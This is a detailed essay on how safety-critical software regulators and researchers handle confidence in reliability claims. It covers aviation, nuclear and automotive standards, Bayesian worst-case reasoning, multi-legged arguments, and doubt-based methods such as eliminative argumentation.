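Daniels and Tudor go further and object to most statistical claims about software, even modest ones. A program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 runs will pass 65,535 tests and fail the next. A program that mishandles 29 February could start in March 2016, run perfectly for 35,040 hours, and then fail on the next leap day.

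These examples are a warning against careless testing more than against statistics. If testers picked dates at random, 4,603 tests would have about a 96% chance of including a 29 February. Even if they missed it, a claim that the program fails on fewer than 1 day in 1,000 would still be true, since leap days are rarer than that. The British nuclear regulator requires every test to start from the same state, and the overflowing counter breaks that rule. But Daniels and Tudor are right that testers can easily overlook such dependencies.

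A more serious weakness in the argument for leaving confidence unstated is that it shows testing cannot establish the target, but does not show that good practice can. Littlewood and Strigini described the official position as requiring a very low probability of failure and then, because nobody can prove it, accepting some other, insufficient method. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they acknowledged that some people called this a caricature and that others now used the pair's own argument to defend the aviation guideline. They replied that if a probabilistic argument shows limited grounds for confidence in a new system, the people deciding whether to use it need to know that.

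Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that the reliability of some software, though not all, can be quantified. Where it can, a developer who merely follows a standard, without producing a figure, may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Standards that put a number beside a list of techniques

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, takes a middle course by giving each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs) both a numerical target and a set of recommended techniques. An optional annex also specifies how much operating experience would support a claim for software already in use.

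| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for continuous use | Demands without failure for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 460,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 46,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 4,600 |
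| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 460 |

The annex is demanding because its test counts are large enough to support the better end of each range, while a tenth as many tests would support the worse end.

The table does not establish that software built with SIL 3 techniques fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that specialists still could not agree on what the use of these techniques entitled anyone to claim. They also thought that such standards confuse evidence that a program may be perfect with evidence that an imperfect program fails at a particular rate. In their view, good practice directly supports only the first claim, because it aims to remove faults altogether.

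The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, separates the two more clearly. Developers grade a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. These three grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. At ASIL D, random hardware faults should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. For software, the standard sets no failure rate and instead has tables showing how strongly it recommends each method at each level.

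ISO 26262 also allows developers to divide an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent components, each built to the process requirements of ASIL B. Nuclear regulators are much more suspicious of such combinations. Whether the division is sound depends on how independent the components are, and the Knight and Leveson experiment called that independence into question for software.

### Whether more rigour means fewer failures

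The best evidence for aviation's approach is its safety record. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) reports that, at the time, investigators had not traced any aircraft accident or serious incident to a mistake in developing software from its requirements. Some had involved faulty requirements, which another guideline covers. The later Boeing 737 MAX crashes fit that pattern, since the flight-control software did what its requirements specified.

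This record is remarkable, but it cannot confirm the target. By 2017, the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights. Even if every aircraft had run identical software and every failure had been noticed, that many flights without a software-caused accident would show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate of such accidents is below about 1 in 21 million flights.

The record also doesn't show how much DO-178C contributed to safety. Backup systems, trained crews, thorough incident investigations and fleet-wide repairs ordered by regulators make flying safer too. Isolating the guideline's effect would require comparing similar software developed with more and less rigour. Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of this kind. They noted, for example, that nobody was recording how often formally "proved" properties of programs later turned out to be false.

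The effect of moving up a level is even less clear. Between levels B and A, the probability target becomes a hundred times stricter, while the developer has to meet two more objectives, and the number that must be met with independence rises by 12. There is no known reason why this extra work should make failures a hundred times rarer, though it may well be worthwhile. Committees chose the objectives through discussion and by revising earlier editions, and Rushby reports that there is no good understanding of why they work.

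Lower levels drop some objectives, which makes the argument behind the list harder to see. If all 71 objectives are necessary to show that software is correct, an argument with only 62 must have a gap. Rushby would rather keep every claim and accept weaker evidence for some, or build a simpler argument that is complete in itself. Unlike deleting objectives, either approach would show where confidence is lower.

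### The confidence that aviation may be relying on

Rushby suggests how certification could work even though no one can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. Let *p* be the confidence that the software has no dangerous faults, and *q* the chance that software with such faults fails on a given flight. The chance of failure on one flight is *q*(1 − *p*). If faulty software always failed, *p* would have to be 0.999999999 to meet a one-in-a-billion target, and that level of confidence is not credible.

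The picture changes if the question is whether the software will survive the whole life of the fleet. The chance that it gets through *n* flights is:

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Only the second part shrinks as flights accumulate. If *p* is 0.9, there is at least a 90% chance that the software never causes a failure, however many flights the fleet makes.

That alone would not be enough, since one aircraft type in ten could have a dangerous fault. Experience in service has to provide the remaining confidence. Rushby draws on a worst-case analysis by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, which gives a result well above 90% once the flights already completed exceed a tenth of the total. A thousand test flights would therefore support a total of nearly 10,000. If those also went well, they would support nearly 100,000, so confidence could grow with the fleet.

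Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* starts from the fact that testing before use cannot demonstrate the safety that avionics need. Rushby reports that, in Bishop's statistical model, finding and repairing faults as they appear greatly improves long-run safety under plausible assumptions, even if the fleet keeps flying and some repairs are imperfect.

The model makes the aviation approach easier to defend, because a 90% chance of having no dangerous faults is far more believable than a failure rate of one in a billion. Under the model, however, the approach may still depend on a confidence figure. Nobody has measured whether level A work gives a 90% chance, or how much lower the chance is with level C work.

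Daniels and Tudor report that EASA, the European regulator, would not accept rigorous development practices, known as development assurance, as the only protection against a shared error that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls. EASA preferred, but did not strictly require, different software in the redundant channels. The FAA disagreed, and in 2022 the two agencies were trying to align their positions.

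### Two departures from the checklist

The UK's Military Aviation Authority, set up in 2010 after the Nimrod inquiry, requires an explicit argument, called a safety case, for each type of aircraft throughout its life. The safety case has to cover how the armed forces operate and maintain the aircraft as well as its design, and named senior officers are responsible for the risk to life. Compliance with DO-178C, a civil guideline, can be part of the evidence, but somebody has to argue that it is enough for that aircraft in its military role, because the aircraft may fly in ways that its designers never considered.

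In civil aviation, DO-178C permits alternative methods if the developer explains why they satisfy the safety objectives, and it mentions assurance cases as one way to explain this. Rushby points out that this is hard because the guideline doesn't state its own argument.

Researchers and officials working with the FAA and NASA have proposed a more general alternative called the Overarching Properties. A developer would have to establish three things:

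- **Intent:** the defined behaviour of the system is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the definition says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

The three properties replace dozens of objectives with claims that a reader can understand, and let the developer choose the evidence. They would also direct attention to faulty requirements, which have caused more trouble in service than faulty coding. But a regulator can no longer check the work against a fixed list. For every approval, someone has to make the judgement about confidence that the checklist left unstated, which is whether the evidence for each property is strong enough and how much stronger it should be when a failure would be catastrophic.

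### Machine learning

The checklist suits machine learning less well than ordinary software, where an engineer can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. A neural network gets its behaviour from training examples, and no individual number inside it corresponds to a requirement. Developers could test every line of the program that runs the network and learn almost nothing about whether the network recognises a runway.

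In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA treats systems that stop learning before they enter service separately from systems that continue to learn in use. It plans to proceed in small steps, starting with uses where a failure would do less harm and drawing on industry standards as they develop.

EASA published more detailed guidance in a 2024 concept paper, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The paper adds "learning assurance" to the usual development process, requiring developers to show that their training data are suitable, to manage the training and to verify the trained model. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed regulatory material for trustworthy AI in aviation.

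One objective in EASA's concept paper departs from the tradition of DO-178C by calling for quantified limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. These statistical limits normally hold only with a stated probability, such as 99%, and only if the new data resemble the training data. A developer who provides one is therefore stating confidence in software numerically, but someone still has to justify the assumption that the data are similar.

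## The case for giving each claim a probability

Aviation regulators leave confidence in software unstated, and nuclear regulators attach a number only to reliability claims. Bev Littlewood, Robin Bloomfield, Lorenzo Strigini, David Wright and their colleagues at City, University of London, think a safety case should give the probability that each of its claims is true. They argue mainly that a small doubt about a claim can matter more than the risk the claim describes, because if an operator claims a tiny risk and is wrong, the real risk may be thousands of times higher.

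### Confidence as a degree of belief

The probability is subjective. It measures how strongly an assessor believes a claim after considering the evidence, so two assessors with the same evidence may give different figures. An assessor with 90% confidence in a claim should be willing to bet $9 to win $1 that it is true.

Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a number to a phrase such as "high confidence" because a number puts test results and expert judgement on the same scale, so one calculation can use both. It also lets an assessor work out how doubt about a claim affects the chance of an accident.

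Engineers have tried to allow for doubt informally. At Sizewell B, part of the reasoning seems to have been that assessors were fairly confident in a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000, so they could claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat this weaker figure as certain. Engineers could then put the figure straight into the risk calculation for the whole plant. Whether treating it as certain is justified depends on how much doubt remains about the stronger claim.

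### How doubt adds to the risk

Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − *x* that a system's probability of failure on demand is at most *y*, but can't say anything more precise. The expert's doubt is then *x*. Bloomfield and colleagues worked out the highest chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand that is consistent with this belief.

That chance is the average of all the pfds the expert considers possible, weighted by how likely each one is. To find its highest value, assume the worst in both cases:

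- If the claim is true, the pfd is as high as the claim allows, which is *y*.
- If the claim is false, the system fails on every demand, so the pfd is 1.

The claim is true with probability 1 − *x* and false with probability *x*. The chance of failure is therefore at most:

(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

Suppose the plant needs an overall chance of failure of 1 in 1,000 and the expert can argue for 1 in 10,000. Setting *x* + 0.0001 − 0.0001*x* equal to 0.001 gives *x*, the expert's doubt, as about 0.0009. The expert must therefore be 99.91% confident in the stronger claim before treating the weaker one as certain. With 99% confidence, the worst-case chance of failure is about 1 in 100, ten times what the plant needs.

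A stronger claim would barely help. An expert with 99% confidence in a pfd of 1 in 100,000 still gets a worst case of about 1 in 100, and so does one with 99% confidence that the system can never fail. The doubt and the claimed pfd both have to be smaller than the target. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would claim that much confidence or be believed if they did.

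The bound is harsh even for claims that meet the British nuclear standard. With 95% confidence in a pfd of 1 in 1,000, the worst case is a failure about once in 20 demands. This assumes that if the claim is false, the system fails every time. An assessor who knows that the system has passed thousands of valid tests can rule that out.

### When doubt outweighs the claimed risk

A more general formula lets the assessor choose how bad things would be if the claim were wrong. Let P(ok) be the confidence that the claim is right, R(ok) the risk if it is right, and R(not ok) the risk if it is wrong. The overall risk is:

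R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply this to a claim that a system fails catastrophically at most once in a billion demands. An assessor is 99% confident in the claim and sure that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands even if the claim is wrong. The overall risk is then:

0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

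This is 1 in 100,000, or about ten thousand times the claimed risk, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Improving the claim to one in a trillion would hardly change the total, but halving the doubt through further checks would halve it. A developer with money left to spend should therefore look for mistakes in the safety case before arguing for a lower failure rate.

Claims of very high safety sometimes turn out to be badly wrong, and Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. They don't have figures for how often this happens, and suggest that companies and regulators study past claims to find out. Until someone does, the 1% and the 1 in 1,000 in the example are only illustrations.

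An assessor can also lower the overall risk by limiting how bad the system could be if the main claim fails. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident on at most 1 flight in 10 million, but the other 10% have one on 1 flight in 100. Without further information, a passenger on a new type faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. If the manufacturer can show that the aircraft would have an accident on no more than 1 flight in 10,000 even if its main claim is wrong, the passenger's risk falls to about 1 in 100,000.

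Strigini calls this a "backup" claim. Safety analyses often contain the material for one, but that material looks unnecessary if everyone treats the main claim as certain. He thinks regulators are right to want it anyway. It helps most early in a system's life, before there is much operating experience.

A backup claim also makes the Sizewell reasoning more realistic. If the expert could show that a claim of 1 in 10,000 was off by at most a factor of 100, about 91% confidence in the claim, instead of 99.91%, would be enough for an overall figure of 1 in 1,000. But the expert would have to defend the factor of 100, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such limits are harder to defend than the simple worst case.

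The same formula can reduce how much testing a developer needs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, consider a protection system that assessors are 90% confident has no dangerous faults. Testing has shown that, if it does have any, it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100. The overall chance of failure is then below 10% of 1 in 100, or 1 in 1,000. Showing 1 in 100 takes only about a tenth as many tests as showing 1 in 1,000 directly. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that this argument is simplified, because the assessors would have to justify treating their beliefs about faults and about failure rates separately.

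### How real assessors spread their doubt

Few assessors believe that a system either meets its claim or fails every time. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore also studied beliefs that spread smoothly over many possible pfds. The very unsure assessor described earlier, who thought a pfd of 0.003 most likely but expected failures at a rate of 0.01, was about 67% confident that the system belonged in SIL 2 (a pfd between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100) or better. If the assessor were any less confident, the expected pfd would fall in SIL 1, even though the most likely value would still be in the middle of SIL 2.

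To see whether real beliefs had this lopsided shape, the researchers asked 12 European experts to judge a safety function from a published nuclear case study. The experts first judged it after a 20-minute presentation. They revised their judgements after individually asking for more information, again after seeing everything the others had been given, and a third time after a discussion. Three doubted the system so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The rest were about 90% confident in SIL 2 or better, yet their beliefs implied an expected pfd of 0.01, which is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 1.

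Twelve people judging one system cannot show how experts judge in general, and nobody knew the system's true pfd. But the experiment makes it plausible that an expected failure rate can be much worse than the value an expert considers most likely. It also supports safety assessors' existing habit of accepting only SIL 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2 but leaves considerable doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a discount of at least two levels if the argument rests mainly on how well the developer followed a process.

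### What failure-free operation adds

The simple worst case assumes that if the claim is wrong, the system always fails. A single success disproves this. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked out how the worst case changes as successes accumulate. Their method is called conservative Bayesian inference.

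Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a belief given new evidence. After *n* successes in a row, it multiplies the weight of each possible probability of failure on demand (pfd), *p*, by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of such a run. Ten successes remove almost all the weight from a pfd of 0.5 but very little from a pfd of 0.0005.

The expert still states only one belief, a confidence of 1 − *x* that the pfd is at most *y*. The method then looks for the starting beliefs that fit this statement and give the highest chance of failure after *n* successes. They turn out to put all the weight on two values. One is *y*. The other, *z*, is high enough to be dangerous but low enough for the system to have plausibly survived the demands so far. The chance of failure on the next demand is:

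[*y*(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*] / [(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + (1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*]

The method uses the *z* that makes this as large as possible. Bishop and colleagues give results for a claim of 5 failures in 10,000 demands. The table converts some of these results to expected failures per 10,000 demands.

| Demands without failure | Worst case from 90% starting confidence | Worst case from 99% starting confidence |
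|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,005 | 105 |
| 1 | 268 | 30 |
| 10 | 42 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| 500 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

The first few demands make the most difference because they rule out the most dangerous systems. An expert who starts with 99% confidence needs only 50 successes to bring the worst case within 15% of the claim. Establishing the same claim by testing alone, without any prior belief, would take thousands. The demands must meet the same conditions as in any statistical test.

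The worst case never falls below the original claim of 5 in 10,000, however long the system runs, because the method assumes that if the claim is true, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is exactly at the claimed limit. No amount of successful operation changes that assumption. After enough successes, though, most people would conclude that the system was better than claimed.

Experts can get past this limit if they think the system may have no faults, as they might for a simple program whose developers have proved important properties mathematically. Suppose an expert with 99% confidence in the claim also thinks there is a 50% chance that the system has no faults. After 1,000 successes, the worst case falls to 1.9 failures per 10,000 demands, and the expert's confidence that there are no faults rises from 50% to 62%.

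Conservative Bayesian inference is less helpful for extreme claims. In an example from Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's 2024 paper, an assessor is 80% confident that a system has an accident on no more than 1 demand in 100,000. The worst-case accident probability per demand falls to 1 in 10,000, still ten times the claimed limit, only after about 1,000 accident-free demands. A stronger claim held with the same 80% confidence would not reduce the worst-case risk in early operation.

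A result that is conservative for one question may be optimistic for another. An engineer cannot safely estimate the chance of surviving a whole service life by repeatedly multiplying the worst-case chance of surviving the next demand, because the starting beliefs that are worst for the next demand may not be the worst over a lifetime. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore use a separate worst case in their analysis of aircraft fleets.

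### How much one piece of evidence is worth

Most evidence in a safety case, such as a design review or a check on the test equipment, is harder to quantify than a run of successful demands. An assessor can still describe its effect by comparing the probability that the claim is true before seeing the evidence (the prior) with the probability afterwards (the posterior).

A high posterior probability does not show that the evidence was any good, because the assessor may have been nearly certain beforehand. To measure what the evidence contributed, the assessor should ask how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely if the claim were false. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

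odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an assessor gives even odds to the claim that a system is good. If 90% of good systems and 10% of bad ones would pass a check, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the assessor's confidence from 50% to 90%. If 90% of bad systems would pass too, the ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 50%. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good used the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as a "weight of evidence" in their codebreaking during the Second World War.

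Bloomfield and Rushby show that the question can expose weak evidence even without numbers. Suppose a developer claims that a test oracle is sound because it worked well on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, this evidence has no weight for the new ones, because the oracle could have done equally well on the old version whether or not it can judge the new requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend rough estimates such as "low" or "high" for this purpose.

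### A test that faulty systems can pass

When uncertain facts affect one another, assessors can use a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each fact and arrows showing which facts influence which. For each node, the assessor gives the probability of each outcome for every combination of outcomes at the nodes that influence it. Software then calculates how learning one fact changes the probabilities of the others.

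*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses a network to work out how much evidence a successful test provides about a program. The program and the oracle come from the same specification, so an error in the specification can produce both a faulty program and an oracle that does not detect the fault.

The specification is assumed to have a 99% probability of being correct. A correct specification leads to a correct program 99% of the time, and an incorrect one only 50% of the time. An oracle based on an incorrect specification is almost always bad. As a result, about 35% of faulty programs have a bad oracle, although few oracles are bad overall.

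A good oracle passes a faulty program 5% of the time, and the published results imply that a bad oracle does so about 86% of the time. The chance that a faulty program passes is therefore:

65% × 5% + 35% × 86% ≈ 33%

A correct program passes 98.5% of the time, but the likelihood ratio of a pass is only about 3. A pass raises the probability that the program is correct from 98.5% to 99.5%, so the test would seem excellent to an assessor who looked only at the posterior probability.

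The authors then add a check on the specification before testing begins. Somebody judges whether it is testable, meaning that tests based on it are likely to reveal whether it is right. In the model, 95% of correct specifications pass this check but only 20% of incorrect ones do. A correct specification that passes also leads to a good oracle 99% of the time, compared with 70% for one that does not. Among faulty programs whose specification passes the check, only about 10% have a bad oracle. The chance that such a program passes its tests becomes:

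90% × 5% + 10% × 86% ≈ 13%

With the same tests, the likelihood ratio of a pass rises from about 3 to more than 7, and the probability that a program is faulty despite passing falls from about 0.5% to 0.15%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that similar reasoning may lie behind some of the objectives in the aviation guideline DO-178C, such as ensuring that each detailed requirement can be verified. A probability model can thus supply a reason that is missing from the checklist.

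There is little reason to trust the exact figures. The authors say they "plucked" the inputs "from the air", and one printed input does not match the results. Their table gives 30%, not 86%, as the chance that a bad oracle passes a faulty program. With 30%, the proportion of faulty programs that pass falls from about 14% to 8% when the check is added. The check still helps, but both the original problem and the improvement are smaller than in the published results. The discrepancy also shows that an error can easily go unnoticed in a network whose outputs look plausible.

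### Two lines of evidence for one claim

If one line of evidence leaves doubt about a claim, a developer can add another to form what engineers call a multi-legged argument. The second leg acts as a backup. Even if the testing was flawed, for example, a mathematical proof might still support the claim. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a Bayesian network to examine how much a second leg helps.

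In the example, the claim is that a system's pfd is below 1 in 1,000. In the testing leg, the system passes a long series of tests. In the verification leg, engineers formally check the system against its specification. An incorrect oracle could undermine the tests, and an incorrect specification could undermine the verification. Under the example's assumptions, an incorrect oracle never reports a failure, and every system passes verification against an incorrect specification.

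With one plausible set of beliefs, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. This is a real improvement. But if the legs were completely independent and one could simply multiply the doubts, only about 1.4% would remain. (Whether and how assessors should combine confidence in different claims is a wider question.)

The benefit of a second leg depends heavily on whether the same mistake can affect both legs. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the system passes both verification and 4,602 tests. The remaining doubt is about 0.02% if the oracle that judges the test results is always right when the specification is wrong, but about 10%, more than 400 times higher, if the oracle is always wrong in that case. A developer planning a second leg should therefore ask which errors the two legs would share.

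Littlewood and Wright also found that passing every test can reduce confidence in a claim. In one case, an expert starts out 99.6% confident in the claim and thinks the pfd is probably about 4 in 10,000. At that rate, the system should fail about seven times in 17,921 tests. When it doesn't fail at all, the expert begins to suspect that the oracle is missing failures, and the probability of a bad oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. Bad oracles tend to go with bad specifications, which tend to go with unsafe systems, so confidence in the claim falls to 67%.

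A second leg can have the same effect even when it would increase confidence on its own. In the paper's example, the system passes all 10,006 tests and the verification succeeds.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim | Chance that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.03% |
| Verification only | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| Testing only | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

The expert in this example believes that fewer than 1 system in 100 is free of faults. Verification against a correct specification would reject almost all faulty systems, so a system would rarely pass, whereas every system passes against an incorrect specification. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the specification is incorrect by over 100.

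When no tests have been run, verification is worthwhile because it rules out most of the unsafe systems built to a correct specification. After 10,006 successful tests, hardly any such systems remain to be ruled out, so verification mainly raises suspicion about the specification, and with it the oracle that judged the tests.

Nobody knows whether this happens in practice. Littlewood and Wright found the examples by searching numerically for beliefs that would produce them, and they accept that some of these beliefs look unrealistic. Their assumptions about incorrect specifications and oracles probably also strengthen the effect. The effect cannot occur with every kind of claim. In the same model, successful tests can never reduce confidence that a system is completely free of failures, because such a system is certain to pass them.

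The examples are still a useful warning about adding up favourable evidence, because a result that looks too good may mean the check isn't working. The authors found these effects by analysing the model's equations, and they doubt that someone who only typed in numbers and read off the answer would have noticed or understood them.

### Whether the starting belief is arbitrary

A common objection to this approach is that it has to start from a prior probability, which may be just one person's opinion. Another person could choose a different prior and reach a different conclusion. A precise-looking figure would then give an opinion more authority than it deserves.

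A regulator who approves a system must be confident enough in its safety, even if nobody writes that opinion down as a number. Describing confidence in words can also hide disagreement. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report, planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. If two assessors write down 90% and 99%, they can at least see that one has ten times as much doubt as the other.

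Conservative Bayesian inference also requires less expert judgement. A full Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible pfd, which few experts could honestly provide. The conservative method needs only one statement of confidence and assumes the worst about everything else.

With enough evidence, differences in starting confidence soon matter less. In the earlier table, the worst cases for experts with 90% and 99% confidence differ by a factor of almost ten before the system has run, but by about 14% after 500 successes. The two experts can then reach the same decision about whether to use the system, despite their different priors.

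The reply is much weaker for claims that nobody can test. In the example of a one-in-a-billion claim, raising the doubt from 1% to 10% makes the overall risk ten times higher, and no feasible amount of testing before use would settle which figure is right. The estimated risk depends almost entirely on how likely experts think the claim is to be wrong and how bad they think the system would be if it were. Experts have the least data for these two judgements, so the accuracy of the result depends heavily on how well they estimate.

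Numbers can also mislead decision-makers. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, engineers were seriously worried about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore calculate confidence only after they have checked the logic of a safety case and looked for reasons its claims might be wrong. They use the results mainly to compare parts of an argument and see which assumptions matter most.

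## The case for recording doubts about each claim instead of scoring it

A probability shows how much an assessor doubts a claim, but not why, or what work would remove the doubt. Some safety engineers therefore want authors to record each reason for doubting a claim and what they did about it. These engineers disagree about how to turn that record into a verdict.

### A separate argument for confidence

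Hawkins's advice to separate arguments about hazards from arguments about trust dates from 2011. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, divided the safety case into a safety argument and a confidence argument. The safety argument contains only claims about how the system controls its hazards. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument.

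The confidence argument attaches to the safety argument at marked points, which appear as small black rectangles on the lines of the diagram. In the case for the shutdown computer, an author could put marks on:

- an inference, such as the step from "the sensors are accurate, the program is correct and the signal arrives in time" to "the computer shuts the reactor down when it should", because those three subclaims may not be enough
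- an item of context, such as the list of faults the computer has to deal with, because the list may be incomplete
- an item of evidence, such as a report of 4,603 successful tests, because it may not support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in 1,000.

An author can rarely settle such questions with certainty. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "assurance deficit" for any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. A deficit means there could be an undetected fault. For example, if nobody has checked a program for endless loops, the claim that it always produces an answer may well be true, but a check might prove it false.

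At the mark beside the test report, the author would argue separately that the report is trustworthy and that it is appropriate. It is trustworthy if the testers followed the procedure, used the right version of the program and recorded the results correctly, and appropriate if tests of this kind can support this claim. Trustworthiness is usually easier to argue, so asking for both stops authors from neglecting the harder question.

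Suppose the tests relied on a simulator that engineers had never compared with real data from a coolant leak. The author would record this as a deficit, and could accept it if a comparison was unlikely to reveal a problem, perhaps because the simulator had matched real data from similar faults. The author could also accept it if the safety case barely depended on the simulator's accuracy, perhaps because a simple hardware system would shut the reactor down in a leak anyway. Otherwise, the operator could add such a system, restrict how the plant runs, find independent evidence or validate the simulator.

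Authors could go on closing deficits forever, so Hawkins and colleagues would let them stop when the effort spent on a deficit is in proportion to the risk it poses. This resembles the proposal made after Sizewell B that operators should be "as confident as reasonably practicable".

The method can be laborious. In the paper's insulin pump example, one deficit is that a word processor might have corrupted the design document. The argument for accepting this deficit is that nobody has reported such a fault and tests of the pump would expose an error in the document. Arguing every marked point in a large case may be impractical, so Hawkins and colleagues would start with the parts of the argument most important to reducing risk. They would also check whether separate lines of evidence share a deficit, such as an error in a specification they rely on.

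The marked points partly answer Rushby's worry that authors will pile up confidence arguments "just in case". An author cannot add general reassurance, such as a description of the company's experience, without attaching it to a particular step. But nothing limits how much the author can attach there. There is also little evidence that separating the confidence argument from the safety argument helps. Hawkins and colleagues report only that, in their preliminary experience, it made arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller. According to *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments*, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, recommends a separate confidence argument.

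Hawkins and colleagues think that, unless the evidence is purely statistical, someone has to work out in words where the uncertainty comes from before anyone can quantify it. They do not object to numbers in principle, and they leave the quantifying to people who find it useful.

### Confidence as doubts removed

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method called eliminative argumentation. It follows the philosopher Francis Bacon's idea that a hypothesis gains support when people rule out ways it could be false, not simply when they collect examples that fit it. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) accordingly defines confidence as the "absence of doubt". By this definition, a successful test adds no confidence until someone has identified the doubt it removes.

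The method classifies defeaters by the part of the argument they challenge. The definitions below come from *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012), and the examples apply them to the shutdown computer.

| Kind of defeater | Reason for doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Something contradicts the claim itself | The computer ignored two high readings during a trial |
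| Undermining | The evidence may be wrong | The testers used an old version of the program |
| Undercutting | The evidence may be right, but the claim may not follow from it | The tests did not include coolant leaks |

The distinction is useful because each kind of defeater calls for different work. An engineer could address the undermining defeater by checking the version number in the test records. That check would not help with the coolant leaks missing from the tests, which require more tests or a narrower claim.

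Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, apply the method to a medical device with a keypad. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs that show no user errors. Six doubts remain to be dealt with:

- The experts may have reviewed an old design.
- Their review may have been poor.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
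- There may have been too few trials.
- The users may have been untypical.
- The conditions of use may have been untypical.

In the example, the developers have dealt with all but the last two of the six doubts. Confidence in the claim is therefore 4|6, which is read as "4 out of 6" but is not a fraction or the probability that the claim is true. A score of 0|6 would mean no confidence, and 6|6 would mean no identified doubt was left.

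A determined critic can always think of another doubt, such as whether the people who checked the logs were competent. Goodenough and colleagues propose stopping when further doubts are no longer credible. They accept that this is a judgement, but the diagram shows where the author stopped, so a reviewer can disagree with that decision.

BlackBerry QNX prepared safety cases for its operating system in six of the years from 2010 to 2016, using Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Bayesian networks. For its 2018 certification, the company switched to eliminative argumentation. It found that this method let people challenge the structure of the argument as well as the evidence, and thought this made the case "more honest". This is the company's opinion of its own work, but it had little need to switch, since auditors had already accepted the safety cases it prepared with a numerical method.

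### What a count of doubts leaves out

The score is much harder to defend than the list of doubts behind it. In *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (2016), Patrick Graydon, who co-wrote the 2011 paper with Hawkins, imagines two doubts about a test report. The testers may have used the wrong version of the software, and a random memory error may have corrupted the report while someone was writing it. An author who removes only one of these doubts scores 1 out of 2, whichever it is, even though the wrong version is a serious possibility and the memory error is far-fetched.

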